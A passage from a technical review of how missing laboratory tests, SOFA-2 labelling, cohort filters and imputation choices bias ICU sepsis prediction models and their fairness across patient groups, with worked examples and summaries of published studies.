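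The liver and clotting rules matter more for labels because an ICU has no bedside substitute for a bilirubin or platelet result. When Ranzani and colleagues developed SOFA-2, they mainly assumed normal values for missing data and checked whether an analysis of complete records gave similar findings. Researchers who use the score have done much the same. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026), the liver component was missing for 27.7% of patients on their first ICU day and the clotting component for 14.2%, while the lung and kidney components were more than 99% complete. The researchers assumed normal values at first and used forward fill afterwards. More than half of the grades they carried forward were zeros.

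They also tried multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values estimated from the patient's other data. It predicted death within 30 days less well than assuming normal values did. That is a reason to assume normal values when predicting death, but it does not show that the unmeasured organs were normal. Clinicians tend to skip tests in patients who are doing well, so a rule that gives untested patients low scores can rank the risk of death correctly while missing individual cases of liver failure. A sepsis label requires the actual grade, because missing a single 2-point rise can label a patient with sepsis as a non-case.

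### Whether SOFA-2 has changed the definition of sepsis

The definition of sepsis had not changed when Zhu and colleagues published their study in May 2026. They recommend using both the original SOFA score and SOFA-2 until experts establish updated criteria. Replacing the original score with SOFA-2 in the Sepsis-3 rule changes many labels. The two scores gave the same sepsis label to 89.6% of patients with suspected infection, while 6.8% had sepsis only by SOFA-2 and 3.5% only by the original score.

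ICU mortality was 9.2% among patients with sepsis only by SOFA-2, 8.3% among those with sepsis only by the original score, and 6.7% among those with sepsis by neither. The scores disagreed mostly because of their lung and kidney grades. In the two US databases, about half of the patients whom only SOFA-2 identified met the conditions for using an oximeter reading in place of a blood gas. When both scores indicated sepsis, they placed its onset in the same hour in 61% of cases, while SOFA-2 placed it earlier in 23% and later in 16%.

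Some of these differences may reflect which data a hospital collects. In *SOFA-2 reclassification*, a letter about another large comparison of the two scores, Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026) points out that data for the respiratory component were unavailable in 40,576 admissions (30.2%), and that availability differed substantially between the old and new scores. A patient can move from "no sepsis" to "sepsis" because the new score accepts a measurement that the hospital happened to record. A model builder who switches to SOFA-2 should count how many labels change in each patient group, and how many of those changes come from a component that was missing under the old score.

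### When organ failure appears late

Missing tests can delay a sepsis label. Lam, Boussina and colleagues (*The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, JAMIA Open, 2024) measured this delay in 5,985 patients with sepsis at two University of California San Diego hospitals between January 2021 and June 2024. They used the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) definition of sepsis, which differs from Sepsis-3 and requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate, and at least one sign of organ dysfunction. Five of the organ dysfunction signs come from blood tests: bilirubin, creatinine, lactate, platelets and a measure of clotting time.

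The researchers compared the time when the record first showed organ failure with the time when clinicians first suspected infection. They also counted how many of the five tests had no result in the six hours before suspicion.

| Where sepsis developed | Organ failure recorded after suspicion | Median delay in those patients | Missing tests, failure recorded after suspicion | Missing tests, failure recorded before suspicion |
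|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 48.7% | 1.7 hours | 4.23 of 5 | 2.83 of 5 |
| Wards | 30.8% | 6.8 hours | 4.04 of 5 | 3.38 of 5 |
| ICU | 14.4% | 6.0 hours | 3.98 of 5 | 3.19 of 5 |

Late organ failure was least common in the ICU, probably because staff there test more often. But even ICU patients whose organ failure appeared early were missing more than three of the five tests in the hours before suspicion. Among the tests that eventually revealed the organ failure, lactate was missing significantly more often in the late group in all three places, and creatinine was missing significantly more often in that group in the emergency department and the ICU.

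Part of the link between missing tests and late organ failure follows from how the researchers defined the groups. A blood test can reveal organ failure before suspicion only if somebody has already done it, so the early group was bound to have more results. The researchers also could not tell whether a patient's organs had failed before the first abnormal result. Lam and colleagues argue that this had often happened, since the underlying process usually starts more than a few hours earlier. Several of the researchers founded or work for Healcisio, a company that sells decision support tools, and they plan to develop an AI system that orders tests for high-risk patients. The counts in the table do not depend on that plan, but the suggestion that earlier testing would speed up treatment needs a trial.

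A six-hour delay in testing can eliminate the whole warning period. Suppose sepsis begins at hour 10, the blood test that reveals it is done at hour 16, and the program uses the test time as the onset. If the model builder then shifts the label six hours earlier, as the Challenge organisers did, the model learns to warn at hour 10. The published results would show six hours of warning, even though the warning came just as sepsis began.

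All the San Diego patients eventually had a recorded organ failure. Untested patients could enter the study only if their vital signs, urine output or need for a ventilator met the definition, so the study does not estimate how many cases were missing altogether. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe the underlying difficulty as a deadlock in which doctors order tests when they already suspect sepsis, so the data are missing for the cases they overlook.

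### Two groups with the same amount of sepsis

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with sepsis. Clinicians test 90 of the septic patients in group A and 70 of those in group B, the tests are always right, and the program labels everyone else as free of sepsis. The true prevalence is 10% in both groups, but the labelled prevalence is 9% in group A and 7% in group B. A model calibrated to the labels in each group will therefore underestimate the average risk by 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

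In general, the labelled risk equals the true risk multiplied by the share of septic patients who are tested:

P(label = 1) = P(sepsis) × P(tested | sepsis)

The formula does not include the number of tests on patients without sepsis, so a group's overall testing rate can be misleading. The program still misses three times as many cases in group B as in group A even if clinicians test 400 patients in group B and 300 in group A.

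The error matters when staff use one alert threshold for everyone. Suppose two patients, one from each group, have a true risk of 12%, and within each group clinicians miss the same share of cases at every level of risk. The model estimates a risk of 10.8% for the patient in group A and 8.4% for the patient in group B. With a threshold of 10%, only the patient in group A triggers an alert.

The model can make this error only if its inputs help distinguish the groups. A hospital code, a diagnosis or a pattern of earlier visits may be enough, even without race or sex. If the inputs carry no information about the group, the model learns the average labelled prevalence of 8% and underestimates everyone's risk by 20%, so there is no performance gap between the groups.

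### When undertesting creates a performance gap

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined more generally when missing tests lead to a gap between patient groups. Their causal model includes the patient's group (A), the recorded features (X), whether the patient was tested (T), the true condition (Y) and the label (Ỹ). Clinicians decide whom to test based on the features and, possibly, the group. The label equals the true condition if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, so Ỹ = Y × T. The model also assumes that X includes every direct cause of Y. ICU records probably do not meet this assumption, because clinicians respond to signs that nobody charts.

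The paper distinguishes disparate censorship from undertesting. Disparate censorship means only that the groups have different overall testing rates, so P(T = 1 | A = 0) differs from P(T = 1 | A = 1). Group 1 is undertested if, at some levels of risk r, its patients are less likely to be tested than group 0 patients at the same risk, so P(T = 1 | A = 1, r) is lower than P(T = 1 | A = 0, r).

A group's high-risk patients can be undertested even when overall testing rates are equal, and overall rates can differ without any undertesting. Suppose group A has 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk patients, while group B has 400 and 600. If clinicians test 10% of low-risk patients in both groups, but 90% of high-risk patients in group A and only 50% in group B, they test 260 patients in each group. Comparing the overall rates would miss the undertesting in group B. If clinicians instead tested 90% of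 high-risk patients in both groups, the overall rate would be 26% in group A and 42% in group B, with no undertesting.

Undertesting makes sepsis labels wrong only if it causes real cases to be missed. If clinicians skip more tests in one group, but only for patients without sepsis, the labels stay correct.

The researchers measured the difference between the groups' AUROCs and a second gap based on the cross-group AUROC, which is the probability that a random patient with the condition from one group ranks above a random patient without it from the other. In the two-group example above, lowering group B's risks leaves its own AUROC unchanged but ranks its septic patients lower relative to group A's patients without sepsis, which the cross-group measure can detect.

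#### Groups with the same features and the same risks

Undertesting produces no gap between two groups if they have the same distribution of features and the same features imply the same risk in both, because the model cannot distinguish the groups, as in the example where it learned a prevalence of 8% for both. The paper describes this case as unlikely in practice.

#### Groups with different features

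The groups may instead differ in features such as age, while patients with the same features have the same risk whichever group they are in. Whether a gap appears then depends on which group clinicians undertest.

Suppose that patients with a risk score of at least 5 have the condition. Clinicians test members of a low-risk group who score at least 5, but test members of a high-risk group only if they score at least 7. Nearly all positive labels among patients scoring between 5 and 7 then come from the low-risk group. Within that range, the high-risk group makes up a larger share of patients at higher scores, so the share with a positive label falls as the true score rises. A model trained on these labels learns to rank some sicker patients below healthier ones.

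If clinicians undertest the low-risk group instead, the share of positive labels rises with the score, and the ranking is preserved. The researchers proved that the gap then shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the features determine the condition exactly, that clinicians test above a fixed level of risk, and that the risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

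#### Groups in which the same features imply different risks

In the remaining case, the groups have similar features, but the same features imply a different risk in each group, as with the symptoms of heart disease in women and men. The gap can still shrink to zero if the model knows each patient's group and if, within each group, clinicians deciding whom to test give the features the same relative weights that they have in predicting the disease. Clinicians can test one group less readily, as long as its sickest patients remain the most likely to be tested. A guideline that prompts a heart scan only for chest pain would violate this condition for women.

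#### Results in simulated and real data

The researchers tested these predictions on simulated patients with ten features each, so that they knew every patient's true condition. They trained one model on the true conditions and another on labels assigned when some tests were missing, then evaluated both against the true conditions.

When clinicians undertested the high-risk group, both gaps grew with the degree of undertesting. When they undertested the low-risk group, the AUROC gap never exceeded 0.01, although the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06. Another experiment kept the testing rules fixed, with clinicians undertesting the high-risk group, and increased the difference between the groups' features. When the features were identical, both gaps were 0.002 or less. At the largest difference, the AUROC gap reached 0.019 and the cross-group gap reached 0.114, so an auditor who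 compared the two groups' AUROCs would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

In one simulation, a testing rule that suited only one group left the other with a much lower AUROC. The researchers changed how four of the ten features related to the condition in one group, without changing how clinicians decided whom to test. At the most extreme setting, that group's AUROC was 0.844 and the other's was 0.977, with the same testing threshold for both. Applying a stricter testing threshold to the first group reduced its AUROC to 0.710.

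The theory predicts no gap between two groups with the same features and risks when the model receives the group as an input, but the simulations also show that this result applies to very large datasets. Under the strictest testing, the undertested group's AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.977 for the other group, because too few of its cases had a positive label for the model to learn much from them. An ICU dataset with a few hundred septic patients in a minority group could have the same problem.

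The researchers then compared nine kinds of test in MIMIC-IV across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients had significantly lower rates of blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gases and one heart failure test. The researchers pooled the hospital's emergency and intensive care patients and did not adjust for illness, so the results show disparate censorship but not how much of it is due to undertesting.

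Model developers can check some of the paper's conditions directly. They can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of each feature between groups, and will nearly always find that some differ. Estimating the level of risk at which clinicians test each group is harder, though statistical methods for it exist. No one can verify from the labels alone that the same features imply the same risk in both groups, because the missing cases affect that comparison. The paper suggests relying on clinical knowledge for this condition.

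### Training with incomplete labels

The one practical advantage of labelling untested patients as negative is that the model trains on all the kinds of patients it will later assess. Each alternative replaces the assumption that untested patients do not have sepsis with a different assumption.

#### Training on tested patients only

The simplest alternative is to drop untested patients from the training data. The model can then learn the right risks if the results are missing at random (MAR), meaning that testing depends only on recorded data.

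Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, and clinicians test 40 of them and find 12 cases of sepsis. A model trained only on the tested patients predicts a 30% risk for this chart. Under MAR, that is correct. But if the gaps are MNAR and only 3 of the other 60 patients had sepsis, the true risk is 15%, half the model's estimate. Labelling the untested patients as negative would give 12%, which is much closer. Whether to exclude untested patients or label them negative therefore depends on the type of missingness, which cannot be determined from the data.

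A patient with suspected infection can meet Sepsis-3 with one failing organ, but ruling sepsis out requires a grade for every organ. Training only on patients with confirmed labels therefore excludes many patients without sepsis because they lack a bilirubin test, while keeping most patients with sepsis, so the model will overestimate the risk. It is safer to select patients by which tests they had, regardless of the results, for instance by requiring the same set of tests for everyone.

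#### Reweighting

A second option keeps only the tested patients but gives more weight to those who resemble untested ones. The builder first estimates each patient's probability of being tested from the features and the group. A tested patient with a probability of 25% counts four times, standing in for three similar untested patients. This keeps the model from fitting mainly the kinds of patients clinicians test most.

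Reweighting fails where testing is rare. A tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested counts a hundred times, so a single unusual case can distort the model, and no tested patient can represent a kind of patient whom clinicians never test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, argue that this problem is likely in medicine because clinicians often follow thresholds, testing nearly everyone on one side and hardly anyone on the other. Very large weights are an easy warning sign to check for. Reweighting also assumes that the missing results are MAR.

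#### Modelling the hidden labels

Chang and Wiens propose a method that uses the untested patients without assuming that they are healthy. Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM) treats their true condition as unknown and estimates it repeatedly:

1. Train a risk model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's probability of being tested, t̂, from the features and the group. This model then stays fixed.
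3. Give every tested patient the observed result as a target, and every untested patient the risk model's current estimate, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the risk model on all patients, using the targets and a penalty that depends on t̂.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

For each patient, the retraining step minimises

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

where ŷ is the new risk estimate, Q is the target from step 3, ỹ is the original label and L is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The first part keeps the new estimate close to the target. In the second part, ŷ × t̂ is the probability that the patient has sepsis and also gets a test that reveals it, so it should match the original label.

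For an untested patient, whose original label is 0, the second part lowers the estimated risk, and lowers it more when testing was likely. Starting from a target of 0.3, the best estimate in one round of retraining would be about 0.24 for a patient with a 90% chance of being tested and about 0.29 for one with a 20% chance. Untested patients from the less-tested group therefore keep more of their estimated risk than similar patients from the other group, which offsets some of the bias in the labels. For tested patients, the best estimate is still the observed result.

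In simulations where clinicians tested 25% of patients, DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.787. A model that treated untested patients as negative scored 0.657, and one trained only on tested patients did best, at 0.815. However, the tested-only model's AUROC fell to 0.623 in the worst simulated scenario, compared with 0.768 for DCEM. At high testing rates the tested-only model was sufficient, and at low rates no method removed much of the bias.

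Chang and Wiens also tried the method on 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III. The task was to use the first three hours of data to distinguish patients who developed sepsis in the next eight hours from those who never did. About 90% of the patients had a blood culture, so they treated the Sepsis-3 labels as correct. They then hid some labels by simulating clinicians who decided whom to test using qSOFA, a bedside score for patients at risk of sepsis, with different weights on its parts. In the main comparison, one racial group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other.

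DCEM reached a median AUROC of 0.620, against 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels and 0.593 for DragonNet, the best of the other methods. The researchers measured bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate. DCEM's gap was 0.105. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps, including DragonNet (0.088) and group peer loss (0.070). One of the three was a model trained on a single racial group, whose AUROC of 0.342 was worse than random guessing, so a small gap alone can be a poor reason to choose a model.

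This is modest support for using DCEM on ICU data. Even with the full labels, the model separated the two kinds of patient only slightly better than chance, which left little room for differences between methods. The cohort excluded patients who developed sepsis later in their stay. The researchers also simulated who was tested, so the experiment cannot show how well DCEM works when real clinicians choose whom to test for reasons they don't chart. A blood culture supplies only the infection half of a Sepsis-3 label, so the "true" label could still be wrong if nobody measured a patient's bilirubin.

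#### Checking the labels against charts

Reviewing patient charts can give an estimate of how many septic patients the labels miss in each group, which none of these methods can provide. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (2026) describes a program that reads both clinical notes and structured data, which its developers checked against 2,030 manually reviewed sepsis cases at a Michigan health system. An auditor with fewer resources could have clinicians review a random sample of patients who lack the tests for a full label.

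In the two-group example, suppose that clinicians tested 400 patients in each group. Group A then has 10 septic patients among its 600 untested ones, and group B has 30. If reviewers read the charts of 200 untested patients from each group, they would expect to find about 3 septic patients in group A and 10 in group B, enough to suggest that the labels miss more sepsis in group B. These samples give only a rough estimate. Reviewers cannot recover a creatinine value that nobody measured, but they can read that a patient became confused and stopped passing urine, and that a doctor wrote "likely septic" in the notes the next morning.

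## Choosing which patients, hours and tests to keep

After labelling the records, model builders usually discard some of the data before filling in missing values. They drop patients with too many gaps, tests that clinicians rarely ordered, short stays and patients of unknown race, and they merge hours into longer windows. Most of these filters disproportionately affect patients who were tested less, so they can introduce bias before training begins.

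It helps to choose filters that staff could also apply at the moment of prediction. A hospital can apply an age limit by leaving children out of the alert system, but it can't apply a rule that patients must stay at least 48 hours, because nobody knows at hour 6 how long a patient will stay.

### Dropping patients with missing values

Complete-case analysis keeps only the patients who have a value for every input. It works with any algorithm and avoids training on estimated values. But one missing value removes a patient, so the sample can shrink quickly as inputs are added. If each of 11 inputs were missing independently for 20% of patients, only about 9% would have all 11.

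She, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and temporal validation of a nomogram for predicting ICU 28-day mortality*, studied 13,717 eICU patients with sepsis aged 45 or older. Only 911 of them (6.6%) had all 11 predictors recorded, which included lactate, blood pH and total protein. These patients were sicker, with a mean SOFA score of 6.3 against 4.2 for the rest. The researchers found the two groups otherwise largely comparable and advised caution in applying the model to milder cases.

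The difference in deaths was larger than that suggests. The model's reported sensitivity, specificity and predictive values imply that 186 of the 911 patients died (20%), compared with 9% of the full cohort. Patients who died were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to have complete data as patients who survived. If the predictors explained none of this difference, the model would estimate a risk of about 22% for a patient whose true risk was 10%. The actual error is probably smaller, because SOFA and lactate are among the predictors and account for some of the extra deaths. The validation could not detect the error because the validation patients were also selected for complete data.

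The filter also left too little data. The researchers justified their sample size by counting 581 deaths in the training cohort, or 52.8 for each predictor, which is above the common minimum of 10. But they fitted the model to only 420 patients from that cohort, about 84 of whom died, which is fewer than 8 deaths per predictor.

Requiring just one test can change a cohort too. *Early Detection of Septic Shock Onset Using Interpretable Machine Learners* reports that 93% of hospital encounters with septic shock had a lactate result in the six-hour window, compared with 59% of the others. Keeping only encounters with a lactate result would have raised the share with septic shock from 13% to 19%.

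A gentler rule drops only the patients who lack more than a set share of their values. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, set the limit at 20% for patients in MIMIC-III. They also required a 48-hour stay and complete nursing records, and ended up with 1,634 patients. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) kept 33,721 patients from the same database by requiring only 30 hours of data. Even the patients without sepsis in the smaller cohort were very ill, with a median SOFA score of 6 and half of them on ventilators. The best model's AUROC of 0.881 in that cohort was therefore measured on closely monitored patients, and it could be quite different in an ordinary ICU population.

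Excluding patients with incomplete data does not always change the racial mix. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* compared 498 ICU patients who had complete data with 110 who did not, at six hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shares of Black and White patients did not differ significantly, although patients with missing data were more likely to be of unknown race. With only 110 patients in one group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

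### Dropping sparsely measured tests

Model builders can keep more patients by dropping the tests with the most missing values. If 98% of a test's values are missing, nearly every value the model uses for that test would be an estimate. A model with fewer inputs is also easier to install in another hospital. But there is no agreed cut-off, as five sepsis studies show.

| Study | Data | Tests dropped if missing for | Effect |
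|---|---|---|---|
| Zargoush, Sameh and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* | Challenge | At least 90% | 15 variables dropped, including lactate, arterial oxygen, troponin and liver tests |
| *Early Prediction of Sepsis Based on Machine Learning Algorithm* | Challenge | More than 98% | Lactate and total bilirubin kept |
| Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* | MIMIC-IV | More than 35% | 13 of 51 variables dropped, lactate kept |
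| *Development and Validation of a Sepsis Mortality Risk Score for Sepsis-3 Patients* | MIMIC-III | More than 20% | Bilirubin and albumin dropped |
| Shao and colleagues | MIMIC-III | More than 20% | Lactate kept |

A missing-data percentage means little unless the model builder states the denominator. Zargoush and colleagues report lactate as missing in 98% of patient-hours in the Challenge data, but the other 2% contain about 31,000 results, or roughly three for every four patients. A 90% cut-off applied to hourly rows would have removed 25 of the 26 laboratory columns, yet the same study kept creatinine and calcium, so the researchers presumably counted missing values in another way.

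The order of the filters also matters. Lactate was missing for more than 60% of MIMIC-III patients on the days that Sharafoddini and colleagues examined, so a 20% limit on missing values should have removed it. It probably remained in the cohort of 1,634 patients because the other filters had already removed most patients without a lactate result. Dropping sparse tests first would have kept more patients but removed lactate.

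A test that is often missing can be the one that matters most. Suppose two patients have lactate levels of 1 and 6 mmol/L but match on every other input. A model without lactate gives them the same risk. Zargoush and colleagues left lactate out, though they acknowledge that it is part of the recommended first-hour care for sepsis. They also dropped arterial oxygen and the liver tests, the usual laboratory inputs to two of SOFA's six component scores. Their best model still had an average AUROC of 0.91, but they did not report its performance with lactate included.

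Two studies that kept lactate found it to be the most important predictor. In the septic shock study, this finding is partly circular because clinicians use lactate to diagnose septic shock. The MIMIC-III study of 1,634 patients is better evidence of lactate's value because its outcome was Sepsis-3, which is defined without lactate, but the evidence applies only to a heavily filtered cohort.

Fairness is another argument for dropping a test that is measured more often in some patient groups than in others. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B have a lactate result, adding lactate to a model may improve its predictions more for group A and widen the performance gap. Dropping the test could narrow the gap, but possibly only by making predictions worse for group A without improving them for group B.

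Model builders who drop tests with too many missing values should calculate the missing rate for each patient group as well as overall. Suppose group B makes up a quarter of the patients and group A the rest, and a test is missing for 24% of group A and 48% of group B. The overall rate is 30%, so the test passes a 35% cut-off even though nearly half of group B lacks it.

A model builder can measure how much a dropped test contributed by training the model with and without it and comparing the two versions on patients who had the test. The AUROC across all patients may barely change if few of them had a result. It also helps to check which septic patients the model no longer flags without the test.

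### Setting a minimum stay

A minimum stay ensures that the model has some data to learn from and that the outcome comes after the inputs. The fairness study above used the first 24 hours of data and required at least 30 hours, leaving a six-hour gap so that information about the outcome could not leak into the inputs. But a minimum stay excludes patients who recover or die quickly.

Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) give an example from MIMIC-IV in *Equiflow*. They removed 4,006 of 65,366 patients who lacked a creatinine result or stayed less than 12 hours. From their counts, 743 of the removed patients died, a mortality of 18.5%, so the filter removed 6% of the patients but 15% of the deaths. Overall ICU mortality fell only from 7.5% to 6.7%, a change small enough to make the filter look harmless.

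The Challenge data already have such filters applied. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* explains that the dataset leaves out patients with less than eight hours of ICU data and those whose sepsis began within four hours of admission. It also cuts off records after two weeks. Even a study that uses every patient in the public files therefore leaves out many ICU patients.

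Excluding early sepsis makes sense if the goal is a warning, since an alert is no use for a patient who is already septic. But who gets excluded depends on when clinicians test. Shao and colleagues excluded patients who met Sepsis-3 in their first 24 hours. If two patients are septic on arrival, but the blood test that reveals it is done at hour 4 for one and hour 30 for the other, this filter removes the first and keeps the second, whose sepsis appears to begin in the ICU. If clinicians test one group of patients later than another, the training data will contain more of these false late cases from that group, and the model will seem to predict them well because the patients were already ill.

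The prediction time can also affect which patients are kept. *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction*, based on records from emergency departments and inpatient wards, tested predictions from 4 to 48 hours ahead and included only patients whose stay was longer than the prediction time. Fewer patients therefore qualified as the prediction time grew, and the 4-hour and 48-hour results come from different groups.

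A safer approach is to choose a prediction time, such as hour 12, and include everyone still in the ICU at that hour, however soon they leave afterwards. Staff can apply this rule in practice. The builder should also report how many patients died or left before that hour in each group.

### Dropping patients of unknown race

Researchers drop patients of unknown race because they cannot assign them to a group. Shi and colleagues found that these patients had a higher early death rate than the others in MIMIC-III. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data*, a study of a juvenile arthritis registry, recovered some of the missing entries and found that these patients were more often Hispanic or of "Other" race than those with complete records. A juvenile arthritis registry is very different from an ICU, but ICU patients of unknown race may also differ in background, so model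 builders should not assume that they resemble the rest.

The filter can also make a dataset look less diverse. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, the study of lactate testing in MIMIC-IV, gives the share of White patients as both 68.8% and 82.1%. The lower figure counts the 14.6% of patients classed as "others", whom the study excluded from its final cohort. Without them, 68.8% becomes 80.6%, so excluding them explains most of the difference. Comparisons before and after a filter should use the same groups in the denominator.

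Filters meant to remove patients of unknown race may miss some. *MedEqualizer* (2025), a study of synthetic medical data, removed MIMIC-III patients whose race was blank or "Unable to Obtain", but 15.2% of its final cohort still had their race listed as "Unknown". The hospital evidently recorded missing race in several ways, so model builders should list every code before filtering.

Patient selection can remove small groups entirely. *Hospital Strain During the COVID-19 Pandemic and Outcomes*, which used US Medicare records of sepsis, excluded 37,974 hospitalisations of American Indian and Alaska Native patients because the group was small relative to the others, although that number is more than twice the total size of most ICU sepsis studies.

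Patients of unknown race can stay in the training data, because a model can learn from them without knowing their race. They need to be separate only when the auditor compares groups, and the auditor can then test how much they might change the results. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 septic patients known to belong to group B, and 12 of 30 septic patients of unknown race. If all 30 belonged to group B, the model's sensitivity for that group would be 55% instead of 60%.

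### Merging hours into windows

Merging hours into longer windows reduces the number of gaps without removing any patients. A blood test done every morning is missing from nearly all hourly rows, but from only 75% of six-hour windows and no 24-hour windows. Window lengths vary widely. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* describes a model that uses hourly medians, the fairness study used two-hour windows, and Peng and colleagues used the first 24 hours as a single window.

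Longer windows hide changes. If lactate rises from 2 to 6 mmol/L within a window, a median of 4 doesn't show how fast the patient is getting worse. Taking the worst value keeps the most abnormal reading, and Peng and colleagues did this for daily SOFA scores and clotting results. But the worst value depends on how often clinicians test. If ordinary fluctuation gives each reading a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one of four independent readings crosses it is 59%. Patients who are tested more will therefore look sicker even if they are equally ill. Using the latest value avoids most of this problem.

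Windows must also end at the time of prediction. If a builder groups data by calendar day, a result from 8 p.m. can enter a prediction the model is supposed to make at noon.

A longer input window does not always improve predictions. Zargoush and colleagues compared windows of one to six hours. Longer windows improved AUROC and sensitivity when the model predicted a few hours ahead, but reduced sensitivity when it predicted about 10 hours or more ahead and reduced AUROC at about 15 hours. The study covers two hospitals and an older type of neural network, so builders should test window lengths on their own data. They should also compare the number of results per window across patient groups, since a window that suits frequently tested patients may contain no results for others.

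### Counting who is lost from each group

Research papers often include a flow diagram with the number of patients left after each exclusion, but seldom include those patients' characteristics. Ellen and colleagues built Equiflow, a free Python package that adds these characteristics to the diagram at every step. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical study of heart damage in sepsis using eICU. Excluding patients with known heart disease and then those without sepsis left 17,161 patients. The last step required a troponin result and left 1,094.

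| Group | Patients with sepsis | With a troponin result | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| Black | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |

The remaining patients were also older and sicker. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 69.1, and their score on APACHE IV, a measure of illness severity, rose from 69.0 to 76.3. Part of the racial difference may come from which hospitals supplied troponin data, so an auditor should repeat the count within each hospital.

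Equiflow summarises each change as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation. The researchers suggest looking into any difference above 0.1. This threshold works well for age and severity, but it can miss losses in small groups. For example, the Asian share of the cohort fell from 1.9% to 0.9%, but the standardised difference for that share alone is only about 0.09. The percentage of each group that was kept is easier to interpret.

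In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, such as requiring a recorded medication or a minimum period of follow-up, to general medical records of about 12 million patients in four databases. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. The differences were much smaller in All of Us, a US research programme that deliberately recruits from under-represented groups. The researchers recommend reporting the size of each group before and after filtering.

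Both studies show that filters change which patients are in the data. Neither trained a model, so they don't show how much this harms predictions, but someone building a model can measure that directly.

### Checking a filter

1. Start with everyone the model would score in practice, and list the filters in the order they apply.
2. For each filter, compare the patients it keeps with those it removes. Count them by group, and record their sepsis rate, their death rate and their severity, including measures that need no blood test. Comparing the cohort before and after the filter is less sensitive, as the MIMIC-IV example with its 743 deaths shows.
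3. Train the model again without the filter, using an algorithm that accepts missing values or one of the methods that fill them in.
4. Test both models on the same unfiltered patients, held out from training. Compare calibration and sensitivity at a fixed alert rate in each group. If each model is tested on its own cohort, a filter that removes the difficult patients will look like an improvement.

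Some labels in the unfiltered test set will be wrong because nobody tested the patient, so a difference between the models needs a second check against deaths or reviewed charts.

Step 3 is impossible when the curators removed the patients before releasing the data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives a partial substitute, a method for estimating how large a model's average error could be in the wider population. The builder needs full data from that population on at least one characteristic that affects who enters the dataset, such as age, and averages and variances for the rest. The method gives more weight to errors on patients who are under-represented in the dataset, then increases the weights to allow for the worst case on the characteristics without full data.

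The researchers tested the estimate by simulating biased selection in All of Us. It was a valid upper limit on the loss of performance in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best simpler method. They also trained two models on MIMIC-IV to predict high blood pressure and diabetes and tested them on All of Us, where the estimate came close to the true loss. But the estimate can be too low when the sample is small or the selection is strong. It assumes that the characteristics used account for any link between selection and illness, which is doubtful when patients enter a dataset because a clinician noticed something that nobody charted.

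## Filling in missing laboratory values

After a model builder chooses which patients and tests to keep, many laboratory values are still missing. Logistic regression and most neural networks need a number for every input, so the builder has to fill in a value for each blood test a patient did not have. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review of 107 risk prediction tools based on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

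### What each method assumes

Common imputation methods can fill in quite different numbers for the same missing value. For example, suppose a group B patient's lactate was measured only once in the first 20 hours of an ICU stay, at hour 3, and was 4.0 mmol/L. The average is 2.0 among all patients with a lactate result and 3.0 among group B patients with one. The value filled in for hour 20 would be 4.0 if the last measurement is carried forward, 2.0 if the overall average is used, and 3.0 if the group average is used.

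| Method | Lactate at hour 20 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 1.35 | Clinicians skip a test when the result would be normal |
| Population mean | 2.0 | Untested patients have the same average as tested patients |
| Group mean | 3.0 | The same, but within each group |
| Forward fill | 4.0 | The value has not changed since the last test |
| Multiple imputation | Several draws, such as 1.7, 2.4 and 2.9 | Patients with similar recorded data have similar lactate, tested or not |
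| Neural imputer | One estimate, such as 2.3 | Usually the same as multiple imputation |

#### Normal values

The value 1.35 is the midpoint of the normal lactate range (0.5 to 2.2) used in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024). Normal-value imputation is the only method in the table that treats an unordered test as evidence of good health. It works only if the values are missing not at random (MNAR) in one specific way, with clinicians skipping the tests that would come back normal.

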